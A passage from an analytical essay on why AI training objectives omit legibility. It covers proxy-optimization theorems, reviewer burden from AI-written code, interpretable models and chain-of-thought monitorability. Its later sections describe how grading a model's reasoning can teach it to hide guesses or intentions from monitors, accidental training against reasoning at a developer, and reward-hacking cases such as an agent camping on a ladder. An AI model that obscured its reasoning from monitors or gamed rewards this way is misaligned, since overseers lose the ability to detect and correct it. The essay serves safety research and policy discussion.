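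That second limit comes from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, real floors may be high enough to prevent a net loss. If his example starts at (2, 2), worth 4, optimizing one attribute alone ends at 4.25, a small improvement. Second, the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although omissions can do harm under such a measure too.

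Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the objective eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The worked example meets the condition, since no state with $r = 0$ is worth more than 10 and the start is worth 14. Whether a real system meets it depends on whether a completely illegible output could be correct enough to make up for its illegibility. That is probably possible for a chess program's moves, but probably not for a tax assessment that an inspector has to approve.

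### Trading legibility away or drifting from it

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the assumption that $C$ rises with every attribute, so that legibility always uses resources that could have gone to correctness. This is plausible when a model has a limit on the length of its answer, because 200 words used to set out its steps can't be used to try another approach. It is doubtful in other cases, such as naming a variable "tax_due" instead of "x7", which takes a programmer or a model almost no extra effort.

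Suppose legibility uses no resources, so $c$ and $r$ can each reach 10 regardless of the other's value. Lowering $r$ then frees no resources, and the exchange in the proof no longer works. Every state from (10, 0) to (10, 10) gets the same top score, so the objective neither pushes legibility down nor protects it. The final level of legibility depends on the model's earlier habits, chance, and whatever happens to accompany successful attempts. Legibility would therefore drift rather than fall steadily. Language drift, in which a model's text moves away from ordinary human usage when training does not reward staying close to it, can arise this way.

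It is also possible that legibility helps. If writing out clear steps makes a model more likely to reach the right answer, training on correctness alone will encourage clear steps. The three possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Relation to correctness | Legibility when training rewards only correctness | Effect of adding a small reward for legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Competes for resources | Falls towards its minimum | Legibility rises and correctness falls |
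| Free | Wanders, and may differ between runs | Legibility rises and correctness stays the same |
| Helps | Rises until it stops helping | Little change up to that point |

DeepSeek's test of the language reward on a small model gives a little evidence for two of them. The mathematics results suggest that the choice of language did not affect performance, but the small loss in coding suggests a trade-off between consistent language and performance. Li and colleagues' finding that mixed-language attempts did better also suggests a trade-off.

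The relation between correctness and legibility can change during training. If the worked example starts inside the limit, at (3, 4), correctness can rise to 9.17 before legibility has to fall. A short training run might therefore show only drift, while a longer one that used up the slack would begin to sacrifice legibility for correctness.

### Revising the objective as training proceeds

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level while the system improves the rest. Starting from (3, 4), this raises correctness to 9.17 and value from 7 to 13.17. Starting from (6, 8), it improves nothing because no resources are left. The penalty that kept R1-Zero near a reference copy of itself was a crude version of this remedy, since it discouraged all changes to the model's writing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it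 is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to revise the objective. At regular intervals a person looks at the current state, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. To choose what the next objective should mention, the person compares the attributes' sensitivities:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

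This is the value gained by putting a little more of the shared resources into attribute $i$. In the worked example it is $1/(2c)$ for correctness and $1/(2r)$ for legibility. At (6, 8) these are about 0.083 and 0.063, so the person should reward correctness. Past (7.07, 7.07) legibility has the higher sensitivity, and an objective that still rewards only correctness lowers the value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision of this kind improves value until the most sensitive attributes are about equally sensitive. The proof assumes that the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and that it is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to gain on a mentioned one. Without efficiency, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch the system off at once. Drift breaks the efficiency assumption, because legibility can fall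 without any gain in correctness. If the person revises the objective and the system holds the omitted attributes fixed at each step, the process reaches the best possible state.

DeepSeek did something similar when it added the language reward for R1, although it trained a new model instead of continuing with the old one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Its theorems concern fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues such an objective causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this and still produces something valuable. The worked example shows a much milder version of this pattern, since stopping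 at (7.07, 7.07) gives the best result even when the objective includes only correctness.

Neth doubts that revision can work as the theorems describe. They require the person to know the sensitivity of every attribute, but people use incomplete objectives because some attributes are hard to measure. He suggests a weaker rule, which is to stop when things get worse and try to construct a better objective. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Even this rule can fail if the damage appears late or has another cause.

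The weaker rule is practical for legibility. At ten minutes a draft, an inspector is far too slow to score 16,000 attempts, but could read 50 drafts for each saved version of the model in a little over eight hours. A developer can therefore check legibility during training, even if the lack of a quick score keeps it out of the reward.

### Including legibility at the wrong weight

Even if the developer finds a score and adds it to the objective, the objective may weigh it differently from the way people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead to a bad result even when the objective includes every attribute people value. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant might have an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can still buy cheap ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction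 completely to serve more meals.

Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes have upper and lower limits, there is an objective that increases with every attribute but leads to the worst point on that frontier. In the worked example, the frontier is the arc from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and the worst points are its ends, each worth 10 to readers. Even a modest error in the weights can leave readers with less than the 14 they started with. Maximizing $2c + r$ leads to (8.94, 4.47), which is worth 13.42 to them.

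Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. An objective that mentions every attribute leads to the frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. This makes drift much easier to correct than a trade-off. If legibility can improve without reducing correctness, any positive weight will raise it to its maximum. If the two compete, the developer has to know how much correctness readers would give up for legibility. DeepSeek set a rate of exchange between the two when it added the language score directly to the accuracy score, whether or not readers would have chosen that rate.

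### Qualities that got in without a cheap score

R1-Zero only partly fits this view. DeepSeek's word count was easy to compute, and the company could have used it earlier. The view better explains why DeepSeek left out clarity, which had no such score.

Developers also train for qualities that no simple program can measure. The last stage of R1's training used reward models of human preference, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a learned reward meant to recognize expert writing. On a scale where human writing scored 10.0, the language model Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.8 before training and 8.2 after. Reward hacking may have inflated the higher score, for example if the model learned to write longer text. *Aligning Autoresearch* also points out that non-experts' preferences cannot certify expert quality.

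METR's comparison of coding models also shows that a quality can improve without appearing in the test score. Most of the progress between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. Developers can evidently improve such qualities when they put in the effort. Without a cheap score, legibility is more expensive to train for and the result is less certain, so whether developers include it in a model's objective depends partly on who would pay for it.

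## The view that it costs too much and the wrong people pay

A team may know that readers want legible output and have a usable way to measure it, but still leave it out of the objective because including it can reduce accuracy, take more computing time or add weeks of development. The developer bears these burdens, while most of the benefit goes to people with no say in the decision, such as reviewers, the programmers who maintain the code years later, or a taxpayer who gets a wrong assessment.

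### An hour saved and two hours lost

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a change to a tax program. The new code works but is long and hard to follow. She could spend an hour splitting it into steps, renaming variables and explaining it, and a colleague could then review it in one hour. If she submits it as is, the review takes three hours. She saves an hour, her colleague loses two, and the team is an hour worse off. If her manager counts only the changes she completes, she has good reason to submit code as is every time.

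Economists call the colleague's two hours an external cost, or externality, because they fall on someone other than the person who caused them. More generally, suppose that making an output legible takes its producer $w$ hours and saves each of $n$ readers $s$ hours. The work is worth doing if

$$n s > w,$$

but a producer who does none of the reading gets nothing back for $w$. The inequality also shows when a team is right to leave legibility out. If an hour's work would save a single reader 20 minutes, nobody should do it.

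People can sometimes solve this problem by bargaining. The colleague could offer to do 90 minutes of the programmer's other work in return for a readable change, which would save each of them half an hour. Two people in the same office can easily make such a deal, but an AI company cannot make one with everybody who will read its model's output, especially since most of them don't yet know they will read it.

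The problem is older than AI. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) cites an earlier argument that software documentation is worth little to the developer who writes it, though everybody else loses a lot when it is missing.

### Who checks AI-written code

AI has made code much less work to write, so if the view is right, the people who check it should have more work to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this extra work at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging makes it part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how each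 developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest was due to AI. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjustment for size.

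Reviewers did not absorb the extra load by reading more closely:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues found little sign that other people later had to repair code that nobody had read carefully. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually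 keen on AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The study also did not measure legibility, and AI-written changes may take longer to review because they involve harder tasks. It is unclear how much of the cost was external, since the company paid both the authors and the reviewers. The company could have demanded more readable code but chose to automate reviewing instead. Perhaps readability was not worth the expense, or perhaps managers tracked the number of merged pull requests and never saw what reviewing cost.

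Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tool included, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood, in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers attribute the smaller increases to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and launching apps.

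They also fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. With their estimates for autocomplete, output at a stage, relative to its level before AI, is

$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $x$ is the amount of incoming work and $h$ the human effort, each also relative to its earlier level. If incoming work doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 43%. Even unlimited incoming work would raise it by only 59%.

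The formula gives a rough idea of what legibility might be worth. Suppose the human effort at a stage consists of checking, and more legible code lets people check twice as much in the same time, so that $h = 2$. This would raise output by about 9% at the old volume of code, 40% at twice that volume, and 99% at ten times that volume. On this reasoning, legibility becomes more valuable as code gets easier to write, although a developer who counts commits would not see the gain. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized.

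The study supports the view less directly than it would appear from the headline numbers. A release needs testing, polishing and a decision to launch as well as review, and the study cannot isolate the effect of review. It covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces it examined, so weak demand may be part of the explanation.

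The burden on other people is easiest to see in open-source projects, where the author of a change and the volunteer who checks it may be strangers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. One of its cases is curl, a program for transferring data. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, because its reviewers were spending too much time on plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the invented flaws had largely disappeared. Accurate reports still arrived in large numbers, and many were hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. This is close to a pure case of missing legibility, since the reports were correct but hard to read.

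In their other study, Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News. One team had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, and some reviewers felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The researchers found the discussions by searching for "ai slop", so the posts show how people describe the burden but not how common it is.

### Whether legibility costs accuracy

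Legibility takes the producer's time, and many developers assume it also means giving up accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that this is necessarily so. She was writing before the rise of large language models, mainly about models that make predictions from tables of meaningful data, such as a person's age and number of past offences.

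Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its formula is secret and has more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

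The algorithm that found these rules, called CORELS, has a form of legibility in its objective. It minimizes

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the minimum amount by which an additional rule must reduce the error for the algorithm to keep it. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the minimum is one percentage point.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate and readable models in many fields. Let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ the best model available. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model that is nearly as good:

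$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

A finite amount of data seldom singles out one model, so this set may be large. Rudin suspects that it often is, because very different algorithms tend to score about the same on the same data. If the set is large and varied, simple functions can probably approximate some of its members well, and some of those functions will be in the set too. By this argument, a readable model is likely to exist, but it isn't guaranteed and may be hard to find.

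In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) found no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They did accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. For images, sound and text, where neural networks do better than other methods, they argued that developers could make the networks more interpretable without losing accuracy.

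Rudin's argument is about models that people can read, whereas a lawyer reads only a language model's output. A similar argument may still apply, because there are many correct ways to draft a contract and some are easier to follow than others. If a model makes 16 attempts, four are correct and one of those is clear, choosing the clear one doesn't reduce accuracy, but generating the attempts and recognizing the clear one takes extra work. When researchers have instead trained language models to produce clear answers every time, they have measured some loss of accuracy.

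The team behind the pneumonia model that Lipton described faced this choice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of data they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as a higher risk than one who survived.

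A less accurate system with readable rules revealed the asthma pattern, in which intensive treatment had made the disease look protective. The neural networks had surely learned it too. The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but it could not tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care. The team was planning a trial on real patients and would have had to answer for any mistakes itself, so it chose logistic regression and gave up the extra accuracy.

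Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to test a newer kind of readable model, called GA2M. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can look at each one on a graph. They also tried it on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
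|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA2M made the same error about asthma, but a doctor could see it and delete or redraw the curve. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. Correcting such errors may lower the AUC, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. A developer who judged models by AUC alone would then think the correction had made the model worse, even though it benefited patients with asthma.

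Recent studies of tabular data have mostly found that interpretable models lose little, if any, accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched all the standard black-box models on two datasets and did slightly worse than the best of them on another. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They didn't test black boxes, but they cite an earlier comparison as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They did find that methods that search for the simplest possible model take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

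For this kind of data, the main burden on the developer is extra work. Rudin acknowledged that readable models require harder computation and experts who can define what "readable" means in their field. She also agreed that the burden falls on the wrong people. There was no obvious way to make money from three simple rules, while the company behind COMPAS could charge for its secret formula and did not suffer when the score was wrong. A prisoner may stay in jail longer because of a typing error, and if each of 130 inputs has a 1% chance of one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

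### Making someone pay

If this view is right, better interviews alone will change little. An inspector can explain exactly what she needs in a draft assessment, and the software firm can write it down, but the firm will still deliver the cheaper, less legible drafts if its fee is the same either way. To change that, someone has to charge the firm for illegible drafts or pay it extra for legible ones.

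Rudin proposed two rules for the use of black-box models in high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would have to try them.

For software projects, Baltes and colleagues suggest making contributors do more work before a reviewer looks at a change. Contributors would have to state which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the rest, and bug reports would need a test case that reproduces the bug. They also want employers to set aside time for reviewing and credit it in performance evaluations. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. There is little evidence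 yet on how well such rules work.

The prediction about interviews is probably too strong where one organization pays both sides. The tax authority pays both the software firm and the inspectors. If hard-to-follow drafts add 20 minutes to each of 30,000 cases a year, the authority pays for 10,000 extra hours of inspectors' work. A manager who had never seen that figure might gladly pay for better drafts, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the inspectors how long they spend. Producers whose readers are strangers, such as the people who send reports to curl, would not be swayed by the same figure unless a contract, a law or the project's own rules made them bear some of the burden.

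## The view that it should stay out of the reward

Some researchers think developers should not reward a model for making the reasoning it writes before an answer legible, even when customers would pay for that legibility. They argue that the model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader but reveals less about how it reached the answer.

### Final answers and reasoning text

Almost nobody objects to training final answers for clarity. A tax inspector works from the model's draft assessment, not from the thousands of words the model wrote before it, so the draft has to be clear. Nobody relies on the draft to reveal a model's bad intentions either, because developers already train final answers to look helpful and harmless.

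Safety researchers have a different use for the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, proposes that an automatic monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that someone could block the action or look into it. Models have sometimes stated such intentions outright, in phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor can only use reasoning it can follow, so these researchers also want legible reasoning, but they doubt that rewarding it is a safe way to get it.

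### Why ungraded reasoning can be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. The first is that transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, pass information upward through their layers. They can bring a result from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing it as text and reading it again. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. People can usually read this text because the model learned to write from human writing. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, though this habit is less dependable.

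The reward matters because it can change what the model writes. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at one assessment. It cannot find the relevant rule, so it guesses the figure every time and happens to be right. In eight attempts it admits in its reasoning that it guessed, and in the other eight it gives a confident justification. If the reward depends only on the figure, all 16 attempts score 1 and none has an advantage over the others, so training does not discourage the admissions.

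Suppose a grader also awards up to half a point for reasoning that reads well, and it gives 0.5 to the confident attempts and nothing to those that admit guessing. The mean reward is then 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the confident attempts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes the model admit guessing less often, even though it still guesses just as often, so people who read its reasoning are no longer warned about the guesses.

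The grader could also have helped if a few attempts had found the rule and quoted it, because those would have scored well too and training would have encouraged them. The result depends on how often the model produces each kind of attempt and whether the grader can tell a real justification from an invented one. Graders often can't, and in some experiments training on human approval has made answers more convincing but not more correct.

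Penalising particular content carries a similar risk. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) warns that it can push models to hide bad intentions without changing their behaviour. Choosing examples for a model to imitate may have a milder version of this effect. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen team removed reasoning that showed guesswork from the examples it used at the start of Qwen3's reasoning training. This is a sensible way to teach better reasoning, but it may also teach a model not to mention its guesses.

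Korbak and colleagues do not ask for a ban on grading reasoning. They recommend that developers:

- work out how to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought;
- publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models;
- take the results into account when they decide whether to train or release a model.

If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. If grading the reasoning made a model behave much better and reduced monitorability only slightly, the developer might reasonably accept the loss. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether users should see the reasoning, because user complaints could push developers to train the reasoning to "look safe".

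Under these recommendations, developers would measure legibility but mostly keep it out of the reward. The measurements would still influence the model somewhat if developers used them to choose between versions. But choosing among ten saved versions gives a model far less opportunity to learn how to score well on the measure than grading each of 16,000 attempts does.

Keeping the grader away from the reasoning does not isolate it completely, since training on final outputs can also change how a model reasons.

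### When training rewards a means as an end

An auditor wants legible text as a means of finding errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewarding a means as though it were an end can go badly wrong. Their main example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ |
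| Instrumental goal (the means) | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal (the end) | $M$, a large number | Return to the common state |

The best policy is always to move on. Its average reward per step is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

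Suppose the designer now gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because reaching it is progress. A full round earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward will go to the instrumental goal and never leave, which is the worst possible result by the designer's real standard.

A much smaller mistake has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues define the value $V_*$ of a state by the rewards that an agent starting there can expect later, compared with the long-run average. They describe a mistaken reward $\hat{r}$ as a mixture of true reward and value:

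$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With the figures above, the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than the common state and the terminal goal about 99 more, so the two goals have nearly the same value. Mixing in 3% value is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. More generally, Theorem 1 shows that the agent does as badly as possible under any degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

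People can cause this mistake without noticing. Suppose an inspector picks the clearer of two drafts because she expects to find errors in it more easily. A common method of learning a reward from choices treats her choice as evidence of what she wants for its own sake, so the learned reward favors clarity itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them partly by what they expect to follow, the learned reward differs from the value only by a constant. They also cite an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

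The result applies to legibility only under two conditions that Marklund and colleagues identify. States with high reward must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to spend a lot of time in states with high value but poor reward. Ordinary training on questions does not meet the second condition, because the model writes one answer to each question and a grader scores its legibility once. The model cannot collect the score again by staying where it is. A legibility reward can still be weighted too heavily in such training, but Theorem 1 does not imply a disaster.

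The conditions fit better when an agent works for a long time and earns reward along the way. Suppose it gets 1 for finishing a job that takes 100 steps and 0.05 for each clear progress note. If it spends all 100 steps on notes, it earns 5 without finishing the job. One remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues set out in 1999, is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal and deduct the same amount when it moves away, so that going round in circles earns nothing. Under this scheme, a note would earn reward for improving what the reader understands, and repeating it would earn nothing.

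Two other differences limit the analogy. First, the agent in the example reaches the instrumental goal, whereas the main fear about reasoning text is that it will look legible to a grader but not help anyone find errors. That is a problem with the proxy, and it would remain even if legibility were an end in itself. Second, legibility is an end in itself for some readers, such as the client about to sign a contract.

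The paper therefore supports directly rewarding what legibility is meant to achieve, where possible, more than it supports leaving legibility out of the reward. For instance, the reward could depend on how many planted errors a reader catches. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning text, with an objective that rewards informative reasoning.

### What developers say about grading reasoning

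Developers have said more about the importance of monitoring than about whether they grade reasoning. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, only OpenAI had said by late 2025 that it did not train against its models' chains of thought. Some Chinese developers have openly trained against theirs. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1's reasoning for the language it was written in and later for harmlessness.

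Even a company that wants to keep reasoning out of the reward can fail to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, where CoT stands for chain of thought, draws on Anthropic's own reports to describe three cases:

- With Claude Opus 4, the training signal had access to the reasoning, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.
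- With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- Another error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that someone could have caught the largest error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that 100 random inputs include at least one of them is more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. For rarer errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes too.

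It is unclear how much harm the errors did, because a reward that has access to the reasoning does not necessarily depend on it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the errors are the main cause. Anthropic's safety case relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring, so protecting it was not a top priority.

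By 2026 the large developers agreed, at least in public, that monitorability was worth preserving. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls monitoring "a fragile capability" that development choices could easily destroy, and recommends that companies develop and publish standard tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of the company's research program.

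Outsiders cannot easily check what companies do about it. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026, looking for five things: access to the reasoning for qualified outsiders along with details of the model's design, a legibility score, tests of faithfulness, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much the reasoning adds to monitoring of actions alone. No company reported all five, though each item had appeared in at least one company's reports. The list does not include whether training graded the reasoning, so a company could disclose all five items without disclosing that.

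Davies and Bearman also point out that a company may hesitate to give up any performance to protect monitorability if its competitors might not do the same. They argue that shared reporting would help, but that reputation alone may not be enough, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that its monitorability had fallen.

### Leaving legibility unrewarded does not preserve it

The main objection is that keeping a grader away from the reasoning removes one cause of bad reasoning text but leaves nothing in the reward to keep the text readable. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept this point. They list several threats to monitorability, including drift away from readable language as developers scale up training on outcomes, direct grading of the reasoning, and new model designs.

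Recent evidence suggests that keeping legibility out of the reward will not be enough to keep models monitorable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied the effects of initial training, model design, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. Using imperfect proxies for monitorability, they concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) draw on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models and report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

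This is a strong reason not to treat omission as a complete policy, but it does not show that rewarding legibility would have prevented the decline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is roughly how much of the relevant reasoning the text contains. If a more capable model needs to write less down, its text may stay readable while coverage falls. A legibility reward would make the remaining text clearer without restoring the missing reasoning, and a poorly designed one could lead the model to leave out more.

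The risk also depends on what the reward measures. Under DeepSeek's word count, an admission of guesswork scored as well as a confident justification if both were in English. A judge that scores how convincing or well argued the reasoning is could easily give the admission a lower score. The case for deliberately leaving legibility out of the reward is therefore much stronger when the reward would come from such a judge than when it would come from a word count.

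A customer such as the tax authority can usually avoid the dispute. It can ask for draft assessments that inspectors find easy to check, and the developer can train the model to write them clearly or have a second model rewrite them. If the authority also wants to monitor the model's reasoning, it can ask the developer to measure how readable and complete the written reasoning is and to say whether any of the reward depended on that reasoning.

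## The view that machine checking can replace human reading

Inspectors at a tax authority read a model's draft assessments to find errors. If a program could find every error, or years of results had shown that the drafts were more accurate than the inspectors' own work, the authority could reasonably stop reading most of them. On this view, people often demand legibility out of habit, because reading was once the only way to check work. Where a better check exists, developers can leave legibility out of the objective and concentrate on accuracy.

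### Medical tools that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Some of the most accurate diagnostic systems are neural networks that doctors cannot follow, and critics had argued that hospitals should prefer simpler models even if they were somewhat less accurate. London replied that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilizes mood. They had good reason to use both because the drugs worked.

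Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients are harmed when a simpler model makes more mistakes. For example, if 500 patients have a tumour and a readable model finds 85% of them while an opaque one finds 90%, choosing the readable model means missing 25 more tumours.

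London also disputed the best-known argument for readable models, which is based on a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. He pointed out that the rating correctly predicted patients' risk of death under ordinary care, and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needed treatment. He thought readable models might encourage such errors, because a doctor who can see an association may mistake it for a cause. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. He also wanted trials comparing each system with standard care, followed by regular audits.

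Defenders of interpretability reply that a tool helps patients only if doctors use it well. A doctor who cannot see why a system recommends something may ignore good advice, or follow bad advice when her patient differs from those in the tests. The pneumonia case also supports them more than London allows, because readable rules revealed the problem before any patient was at risk. London's trials would probably have exposed it too, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without the treatment they needed.

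*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. That seems about right, because a radiologist can check the scans herself when an opaque system flags them for her, but has nothing to check when a system decides on treatment by itself.

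### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

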